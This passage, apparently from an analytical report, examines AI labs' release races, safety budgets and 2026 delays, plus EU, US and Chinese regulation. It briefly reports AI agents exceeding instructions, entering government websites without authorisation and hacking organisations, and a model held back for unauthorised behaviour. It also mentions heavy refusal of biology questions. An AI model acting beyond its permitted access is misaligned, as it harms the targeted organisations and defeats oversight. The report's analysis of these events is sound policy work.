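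The first firm to release keeps more than half the market if a second firm enters later. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage. Users' prompts and corrections help improve the product, customers find it a nuisance to switch, and a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster.

Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion a period, an unsafe one costs $4.5 billion, and each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Releasing now then loses $100 million on average in the first period (0.8 × $1 billion − 0.2 × $4.5 billion). Suppose also that the tests are perfect, that both products are safe 72% of the time, and that a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market. If both periods count equally, the model's formulas give a firm these expected profits, in millions of dollars:

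| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 440 | 296 |
| Firm releases now | 484 | 390 |

The firms would earn the most in total if both waited. But in the model's race to the bottom, each earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and end up with $390 million instead of $440 million.

With a smaller first-mover advantage, a firm's best choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. If the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market, a firm that releases alone earns $412 million, less than the $440 million it would earn if both waited. But if its rival releases, it earns $390 million by releasing too and $368 million by waiting. The firms may therefore race only because each expects the other to. If the first firm keeps 55%, neither releases early, whatever it expects the other to do.

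A rival's release can also be a reason to wait. Suppose two firms' products are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe, tests catch only 80% of unsafe products, and the first firm to release keeps 55% of the market. A firm that releases alone earns $340 million, while the firm that waits to see what happens earns $360 million because its rival has taken the risk. If neither releases, each earns only $238 million, so both are better off if one goes first, but each would prefer it to be the other.

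Labs' risks do seem to be linked. According to the dates KTVU lists, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed within nine weeks of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face that their models had hacked other organisations. In the two-firm model, a firm learns more from its rival's experience when their risks are linked. But when tests are good, linked risks also make a race more likely, because if one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, and the firms will have to share the market later.

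Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms go from racing to release to waiting too long. At still higher risk, no firm releases early, which is the right outcome. They also find that competition can make firms release too early even when liability aligns their joint interest with the public's.

In the model, a delayed product doesn't go out of date, which leaves out a cost that worries labs. A real AI system may face a better rival by the time it is released. The model also treats release as a single step, but a lab can use a system internally for months before selling it. The lab can still use that system to help build the next one, so delaying only the public release should cost it less than stopping work.

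### Giving defenders the model first

Some models are good at finding software flaws, which helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask whether a lab should give such a model to defenders before releasing it to the public.

Attackers have fewer steps than defenders. They find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. In the model, each side attempts one step per round and is more likely to succeed with a more capable AI.

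Suppose each attempt to exploit or fix a single flaw succeeds a quarter of the time with the old AI model and half the time with the new one, except that shipping a tested patch always works. With the old model, attackers need 8 rounds on average to build their program and defenders need 13 to ship a patch. If both sides get the new model, attackers need 4 and defenders 7, so attackers still finish first. If only the defenders get it, they need 7 rounds, while the attackers still need 8.

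A one-round head start wouldn't be enough in practice, because users take time to install a patch and attackers can compare the patched software with the old version to find the flaw. Landolt and colleagues note that this comparison used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

The lab in their model weighs the reduction in damage against what the delay costs it. Across the range of abilities they considered, giving defenders a period of early access was best for both the defenders and the lab. They estimated those abilities by polling a panel of language models, which is weak evidence. They also count the defenders' welfare in the lab's payoff. A lab that cared only about sales would choose a shorter period or none, unless defenders paid well for early access.

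Anthropic did something similar with its Mythos models. It had them in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Landolt and colleagues report that one user, the browser maker Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release. The wait was about as long as the software industry's usual limit for keeping a newly found flaw private, which is 90 days with a possible 30-day extension.

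Early access helps defenders only while attackers lack an equally good model. Landolt and colleagues consider only one lab, so their analysis leaves out the possibility that a rival ends the head start. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, withholding Mythos until the autumn would have added less and less protection while the cost to Anthropic kept growing.

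### Six weeks on a capability index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, a lab that made no progress for six weeks would miss about 1.7 points of improvement. In September 2026 the two leading models were about 2 points apart, which is seven weeks of progress.

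The median time a model has spent at the top of the index is also about seven weeks. A model that would have led for seven weeks leads for only one if the lab releases it six weeks late. A four-month wait, as with Mythos, corresponds to nearly 5 points, more than twice the September gap.

On these figures, six weeks is a large part of a leading lab's advantage, as Amodei claims. But the loss depends heavily on timing, because labs advance in jumps when they release new models. If new leaders appeared at random and stayed ahead for a median of seven weeks, the chance of one appearing during a six-week wait would be about 45%. If none appeared, the waiting lab would keep its place.

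The estimate also assumes that the waiting lab makes no progress, which is too pessimistic. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during its training delay, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). But delaying a model that would have helped build its successor may delay the successor too.

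The index also doesn't measure sales. A two-point lead may matter a lot to a programmer who can change models in a minute, but little to a bank that already uses one lab's model and has checked that it works. The index can't rank models that labs keep private, so a lab may be further ahead or behind than its public score suggests.

### The delays of 2026

Some of the labs' delays in 2026 kept finished models from customers, while others affected only models that were still months from release.

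| Date | What the lab held back | Stated reason | Length | What it still offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: general release of Mythos models | Safeguards against hacking weren't ready | About four months | Mythos for cyber-defence partners, other Claude models for everyone |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Tighter controls after the Hugging Face breach | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Its existing models |
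| Early September | OpenAI: wide release of GPT-6 Astra, and its full hacking abilities | Danger of cyberattacks | Days for the wide release, no end date for the hacking abilities | A version that refuses advanced hacking requests |
| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions | No end date | GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | No end date | GPT-6 Astra |
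| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Security of the weights, and alignment | At least six weeks | Its full range |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some new frontier models | Systems for detecting misuse weren't good enough | Until they improve | Its full range |

OpenAI's August pause seems to have done it little harm in the short run. The company announced the two-week halt on 18 August and began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It sold the model first to selected organisations and promised wider access within days, a much shorter wait than the one for Mythos, though it kept Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

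The September pauses were more serious. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, entered government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Altman and Brockman later wrote that the company had lost ground by pausing, but they were arguing for rules that would also bind their rivals.

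A week after stopping that training, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reports that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up easily, so the model would probably have sold well.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A late model costs Meta less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic, because most of Meta's revenue doesn't depend on selling AI.

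In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described several restrictions that are easy to confuse, including a six-week delay to pretraining of a future model, a separate hold on general release, and a limit on employees' use of one model while Anthropic strengthened its monitoring. He said he would extend the six weeks if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by describing the six weeks as a pause in releasing Anthropic's latest model, but the passages it quotes describe the other two restrictions.

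Amodei also said that no particular security incident prompted the training delay, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If so, Anthropic had more discretion over the delay than OpenAI had over its September pause, which came after agents had misbehaved and the public had learned of it.

The 14-day rule announced in the same essay is a much smaller sacrifice. It doesn't delay sales, and researchers can keep using older models to improve capabilities while they wait. If a new model would speed up that research by 20%, going without it for 14 days would set the lab back by less than three days of work. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would set it back by 12 to 18 days. The setback grows as models do more of the research, which is also when a longer wait would do the most to slow AI's self-improvement.

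### Revenue and customers

According to Constantin, Amodei wrote in a reply to a critic on 21 October that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He listed it among nine decisions that he said had been bad for business but had made AI safer. In November he repeated that the company had at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He has an interest in making these sacrifices sound large. Epoch's figures make the loss of several months' lead plausible, but that is a loss of competitive position, and he gave no figure for lost sales.

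Anthropic's revenue still grew very quickly in 2026, though it might have grown faster if Mythos had gone on sale in February. The delay cost Anthropic less because demand already exceeded its computing capacity, so it could use the chips Mythos would have needed to serve paying users of its older models.

A delayed release can cost a lab far more in customers lost to rivals than in sales missed during the delay. Suppose a new flagship model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%. At the third-quarter sales rate of about $1.3 billion a week, a six-week delay would cost around $780 million in revenue, or 0.6% of the cash and short-term investments the company held in June. If the delay also sent 5% of its sales permanently to rivals, Anthropic would lose another $3.4 billion a year.

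Rojas notes that many business customers plan their software around predictable releases, and that OpenAI and Google have kept updating their models often. Anthropic could lose some customers to them if it released more slowly. But Anthropic's programming tools are deeply embedded in those customers' software. The switching costs that reward a first mover in Choi and colleagues' model can also protect an established lab that is late with one product.

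Customers are more clearly unhappy about safeguards than about delays. Anthropic blocks so many biology questions that biologists joke about it, and Amodei says rivals' salespeople use this against the company. Such a safeguard affects customers every day, but few of them notice when a model they haven't used yet is six weeks late.

The training delay can't have affected sales yet, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and kept selling all its other current models. A model whose pretraining starts in January rather than November will reach customers later, so any lost revenue should appear in 2027. The hold on general release could cost money sooner, but Anthropic hasn't named the models it affects.

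An older case suggests that a lab can lose the first-mover advantage and recover. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, and ChatGPT reached the public first. OpenAI took the lead in consumer chatbots, while Anthropic built its business mainly by selling to companies and programmers. The recovery took years and depended on a new market with room for a second company, which a lab that falls behind now may not find.

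### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, the Associated Press reported. They had been up about 7% in the morning. Tech Trenches concludes from the morning's rise that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a cost.

The evidence doesn't fully support that, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus. Anyone who bought at the listing could have taken it into account. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, whatever Amodei wrote.

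The essay also contained good commercial news for Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the company was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, for security, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day as the passage attracted attention, according to Mynavi News. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares for the same reason they sold the others. The rise in Anthropic's shares therefore shows at most that any worry about the delay did not outweigh everything else that happened that day.

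### Signs of haste

But there is evidence that labs have shortened their testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. METR also said that it tested o3 in a relatively short time.

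OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This could explain some of the change, since a program can run overnight tests that once took people weeks. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the tester's account of GPT-4 suggests that people need time to find the others.

Competition had also grown, from no close rival on the market when OpenAI was testing GPT-4 to several by the spring of 2025. The shorter tests are consistent with competition making labs hurry, but tools also improved over the same period, so the change can't be attributed to competition alone. Even Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos, which Amodei presents as a costly sacrifice, was shorter than the testing period for GPT-4.

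Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it needs to keep releasing models in a "continuous and overlapping cadence". It kept to that pace in the autumn of 2026, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and the two 5.2 models in November. The November models came out ten days before the company listed its shares, when a missed launch might have been especially expensive.

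A lab with an overlapping release schedule loses less by dropping any one model, because another is already on the way. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. But the schedule also limits how long a lab can usefully test. If a new model arrives every few weeks, one that spends six months in testing may be out of date before it is released.

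## How much labs spend on safety and what moves it

A lab can cut safety spending by shortening its tests, hiring fewer safety researchers, giving them less computing power or putting off security work. Outsiders rarely see these cuts because labs seldom publish their safety budgets.

Anthropic's draft prospectus spent about 80 of its 261 main pages on risks but gave no total for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic told investors that the returns on safety spending are unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. thezvi, who read the later public version, thinks the company was downplaying how much it would pay for safety, which a company selling shares has a reason to do.

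### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development computing power that went to safety, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share was about 6% between 13 and 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Within the research that AI itself carried out, it was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of safety work.

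Safety's 12% share of the computing power directed by AI agents is already counted in its 6% share of the total, so the two can't be added. Suppose Anthropic's research used 100 units of computing power that week, and agents directed 30 of them. Safety would have received 6 units in all, including 3.6 of the 30 directed by agents. Only 2.4 of the other 70 units, or about 3%, would have gone to safety. Large training runs could explain the lower share, because they use a great deal of computing power and mostly serve to make models more capable.

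Anthropic's accounts put an upper limit on what the 6% cost. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. If all of that had gone to research, and the July week was typical, safety's share would have been about $540 million, or 3.3% of revenue. But some of the computing power served customers, and Tom's Hardware put that part at no more than 27% of computing costs. If it was the full 27% and research took the rest, safety's share would have been about $390 million.

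One week is a small sample, and the share can change without any decision about safety. If a training run uses 40 of the 100 units and then ends, leaving its chips idle, the same 6 units of safety work become 10% of the total. The sample also came before Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins, so it can't show how the company responded. Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly and to let its outside evaluators monitor them. A second figure would be more informative than the first if the company uses the same method.

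### Why the figures don't compare

Measuring safety spending by computing power leaves out much of what a lab pays for. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In 2025, computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses. If safety had taken 6% of computing and infrastructure costs and 15% of everything else, its share of the total would have been about 10%. The company could truthfully report 6%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether it counted only computing, all costs or everything except computing.

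Even two labs that both reported computing power might divide it by different totals. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of a lab's accounts:

| Use | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused in training | 2% |
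| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other research" is safety work, this lab devotes 4% of its computing power to safety research, or about 6% of its research computing. If it also counts the misuse filters, it can report 8% of all its computing power, which is the figure a lab would choose if it wanted to look careful.

It is also hard to decide what counts as safety spending, because some other safety work helps sales, as security does. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its users don't want, and also makes people more willing to pay for it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as a safety technique. It uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide the model's training, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

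*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capability research, so that the definition still works when companies relabel projects to get around a limit. The rule would be sensible for a regulator trying to slow AI down, but it would understate how much safety work a lab does, because work that serves both safety and capabilities would count only as capability research.

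Dean and Larsen want labs to log every computing job, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks), and have an outside auditor check them. Each lab would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of its supposedly harmless projects. Dean and Larsen estimate that tougher auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a lab was trying to cheat. If they mean 6% of all computing power, that would be accurate enough to tell whether capability research had fallen from 66% to 20%, as in their example of a slowdown. But the error would then be as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported.

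Safety measures can also cost a lab revenue, which doesn't appear as spending. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. Faster enforcement could therefore cost it more in lost sales than it spends on computing power for safety research, although some of the violations may have nothing to do with safety.

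Outside ratings don't show how much labs spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies' safety practices in December 2025. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The grades cover things like published policies and risk assessments, so a lab could raise its grade cheaply by publishing more, or spend heavily on research that hardly affects the grade.

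### Counting people

Staff numbers are easier to understand than computing shares. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. After the summer's incidents, it reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, a little under 3% of its staff. It also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and in November announced that more than 100 others would follow. Together the transfers involve at least 5% of the company.

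Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the November group includes some of Anthropic's senior technical leaders, and that the dozens moved earlier came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). These teams make models more capable and cheaper to run, so the transfers probably slowed Anthropic's progress more than moving the same number of people from other teams would have.

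How long the transfers last matters too. The product engineers can eventually go back, whereas Rojas reports that the dozens moved indefinitely. If 150 engineers return after three months, they will have done less than 40 person-years of work, compared with 100 for a hundred researchers who stay for a year.

These transfers may hardly affect the 6% figure. An engineer fixing security flaws needs far less computing power than a training run, and Anthropic may not count security as safety research. Anthropic hasn't said how many people worked on safety before the transfers, so the share of its staff who do now is unknown.

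Google DeepMind researchers wrote in 2024 that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Without the size of the team and of the whole lab, these percentages don't show whether safety was gaining staff faster than other work.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a lab's research spending goes to equipment instead of labour. The aim is to find out whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. If AI does more of the research, staff counts will become a poorer measure of effort, and how labs divide computing power between safety and capability research will matter more.

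### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the largest specific promise in July 2023, when it said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve the problem in that time.

OpenAI's promise covered only 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and none of what it bought later. If the company's computing power had tripled in the following year, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of the new total, even if the safety team had received it all at once.

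In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. These people also said OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%. It might have meant an equal amount each year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. In the second case, OpenAI could have turned down requests for three years without breaking its promise.

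When Leike resigned that month, he said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was one critic's count, and it left out people who worked on the safety of existing products.

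No outside limit made OpenAI keep the promise. Customers hadn't bought ChatGPT because of it, no law required it, and the company published no accounts that would have shown a shortfall. The main penalty for breaking it was losing researchers who cared about it, which OpenAI accepted.

### Why safety gets more or less

Safety research costs more than its budget because chips are scarce and the ones it uses could be serving paying customers. Anthropic told investors that the supply of computing power would limit its growth more than demand would. If serving customers took 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving them brought in nearly $7 of revenue. On the same assumptions, about $390 million of computing power went to safety. It could have brought in about $2.6 billion if enough customers were waiting and would pay the usual price. Capability research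 also gives up sales, but Anthropic expects it to produce models the company can sell later.

Money alone doesn't determine how much safety research a lab does. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but when it can't get more chips quickly, it has to take chips for safety research from serving customers or from capability research. Both of those uses have an obvious commercial return, which safety research often lacks.

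After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic moved staff to safety work within weeks, and OpenAI put more computing power into monitoring. Both companies had just learned of specific, fixable failures that the public also knew about. OpenAI's 2023 pledge concerned systems that didn't exist yet, so its leaders could refuse a request for chips without causing immediate harm.

The November transfers fit this explanation less well. Amodei announced them together with the training delay, and he said the delay was meant to meet a higher standard and wasn't a response to any incident. The summer's incidents might still have persuaded him that the old standard was too low.

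Several other things had changed by then. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* points out that Anthropic had just listed its shares, so it had more money to spend. In October, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about Anthropic's safety and security. Amodei was asking Congress for a law, and could argue for it more convincingly if his own company had already made some sacrifices. thezvi remarks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing because it has no choice, and that outsiders can't always tell when.

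AI has also made security work more urgent, because attackers can use it to find software flaws. According to Mathur, Amodei said the 18,000 issues Anthropic had fixed were typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. If so, other labs would have reason to spend more on security even without incidents or new laws, and part of the increase would have little to do with alignment.

In its measurement post, Anthropic writes that it would expect its figures to shift if labs coordinated on the pace of frontier development. This fits the view that competition holds safety spending down, but it is a prediction by a company that wants such coordination. A better test would be whether the safety share rises when Anthropic has a clear lead and falls when a rival catches up. That would require many months of figures, and only one week is public.

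### Proposals for a minimum share

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's voluntary spending appears to be well below that. It reported using 6% of its research computing for safety, though safety's share of its whole research budget may be higher because the work relies so much on people.

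The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a legal minimum for safety spending, set as a share of a lab's total computing power. The minimum would start at around 5% and rise to perhaps 25% once regulators had a method that worked.

| | Safety share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20%, over four years | Computing power secured by July 2023 |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024 | At least 33% | AI research budget |
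| AI Futures Project, starting level | 5% | All computing power |
| AI Futures Project, later level | 25% | All computing power |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | Computing power for AI research |

If research took between 73% and 100% of Anthropic's computing power, the 6% of research computing power it used for safety was between 4.4% and 6% of the total, so it might already meet the starting level. To reach 25% in the first half of 2026, it would have had to spend about $2.2 billion on computing power for safety, four to six times as much as it seems to have spent.

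A lab required to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety could meet the requirement by calling ordinary research "safety". The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell the difference, since the lab knows far more about its own work and many projects serve both purposes. It proposes making labs publish the results of everything they do with that share, and nearly all the code. A lab that used the share to improve its products would then pay the whole cost, but its competitors would also benefit. The lab could also give the computing power to safety nonprofits.

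Having to publish could also push researchers toward topics that are safer to disclose but less relevant, because the most useful safety experiments may involve a lab's newest models and methods, which it won't want to reveal. The proposal would let auditors approve exceptions. It also starts at 5% because little would be lost if labs misused all of it for capability research.

A minimum for safety spending doesn't limit how fast labs improve capabilities, and in Gan's model labs respond to one by moving more of their remaining computing power into capability research. The AI Futures Project would prevent this by also requiring labs to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers. With 25% for safety, that leaves 5% for capability research. The group assumes that safety research would accidentally produce capability gains equivalent to another 5%, so capabilities would advance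 as if labs used 10% of their computing power to improve them.

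## Whether laws have changed release decisions

Laws have delayed some AI products, but nearly all of those laws concerned privacy, competition, political content or national security. The AI safety laws now in force mostly require labs to assess their models and publish or file the results. The European Union began enforcing the strictest of these laws in August 2026. A legal minimum for safety spending is still a proposal.

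### What each law requires before release

| Law | Duty before or at release | Enforcer | Largest penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Evaluate the model and reduce large-scale risks | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
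| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Pass a security assessment and register the service | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | August 2023 |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also reduce risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model.

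A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to report on a model's risks around the time they release it, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Each company largely decides what is acceptable. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

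SB 53 requires a large lab to follow the safety framework it publishes. The lab can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework could therefore lawfully let the lab relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model without comparable ones, or promise only a week of testing. The lab must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply.

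New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a lab from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The law doesn't apply until January 2027, so no release so far can have violated it.

California lawmakers have also tried to encourage outside auditing. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers that took part. AB 1405 began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors. Neither draft required an audit before release. Labs also have Illinois' SB 315 to consider.

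Of these laws, only China's requires registration before a public launch. It covers services that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes general chatbots. Companies test their models against banks of questions, many about politically forbidden content, and officials can run their own checks. The rules exempt research and internal use, so they wouldn't stop a Chinese lab from using an unregistered model to build the next one.

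### Fines compared with sales

A fine of 3% of a year's turnover equals 11 days of sales for a company whose revenue is steady. It is much smaller for a lab that is growing fast, because the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 but about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that daily rate, the largest penalties compare with its sales as follows:

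| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to sell as much |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Repeat violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU maximum, based on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU maximum, based on 2026 revenue | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |

The last row uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as the estimate for its fourth. By the earlier estimate, only a fine above about $520 million would deter a lab of Anthropic's size from skipping tests to launch a week early. The EU could impose a fine that large on Anthropic in 2027 but not in 2026. California would have to prove more than 500 violations to fine it that much.

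Actual fines may be far below the maximum. According to Soares, the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google in July 2026 under its competition rules for large platforms. That is about one day of revenue for Google's parent, Alphabet. President Trump still accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, so even a modest fine on an AI lab could cause political trouble for the Commission.

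The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a fifth of Anthropic's sales were in the EU, losing all of them would cost about $37 million a day. Within four days, the loss would exceed the largest possible fine based on 2025 revenue. It would keep growing until the company fixed the problem, and some customers would never return. A lab can budget for a fine and release the model anyway, but a restriction would stop it from selling the model in the EU.

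A restriction would hurt Europeans too. Businesses would lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere still had, and the people defending European computer networks might lose one that attackers could use. The more Europe depends on a model, the less credible the Commission's threat to remove it becomes.

### Products that arrived late

Most of the well-known delays in Europe came from privacy law.

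| Product | What happened | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unavailable for about four weeks | Privacy |
| Google's Bard in the EU, 2023 | Arrived two months after its launch in 180 other countries and territories | Privacy |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models in the EU, 2024 | Withheld | Mainly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU, 2024–25 | Arrived about five months after its American launch | Competition |
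| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Blocked by the regulator | Privacy |
| ChatGPT agent in the EU, 2025 | Missing at launch | OpenAI named none |

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because it doubted that OpenAI could lawfully use people's data for training, and because the service didn't check users' ages. OpenAI cut off access in Italy, then restored it in late April with an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. The order led to these changes but didn't require OpenAI to test whether the model was dangerous.

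Google planned to bring Bard, its first chatbot, to the EU in June 2023. Ireland's data protection regulator said Google hadn't yet given it a privacy assessment, and Google postponed the launch to July. Google used the time to explain more about how it handled data and to give users more control.

In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority could block the service in Italy, but people elsewhere could still use it, and anyone could download the model's weights.

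In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold Llama models that could interpret images as well as text, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It was specifically concerned about whether it could train on Europeans' data under the EU's privacy law. Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, so they can't directly explain these earlier delays, though some companies may have been cautious in anticipation. ChatGPT agent launched two weeks before the duties took effect. OpenAI said only that it was still working on access for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, not whether privacy, safety rules or a technical problem caused the delay.

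China provides clearer evidence that a law written for AI can delay a release. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving official approval and two weeks after the registration rules took effect. Several other Chinese developers opened their chatbots at the same time. Registration probably delayed these launches, but much of the official review was about whether the chatbots would say something politically unacceptable.

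Researchers who look only at regional delays can also miss the effect of a safety law. If the AI Act led a lab to test a model for two more weeks, the lab might delay the launch everywhere, and Europeans would get the model on the same day as Americans. To find this effect, researchers would have to compare testing times before and after enforcement began in August 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in the weeks before that date, so the labs might have tested for longer afterward even without the Act.

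### What the safety laws have produced so far

SB 53 has made labs publish documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, days before the law took effect, but said the law formalised practices it already followed. The law may have more effect on labs that publish late. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, about three weeks before it published the model's safety report. SB 53 now requires large labs to publish such a report by the time they release the model. Google could comply by writing the report sooner, without testing the model for longer.

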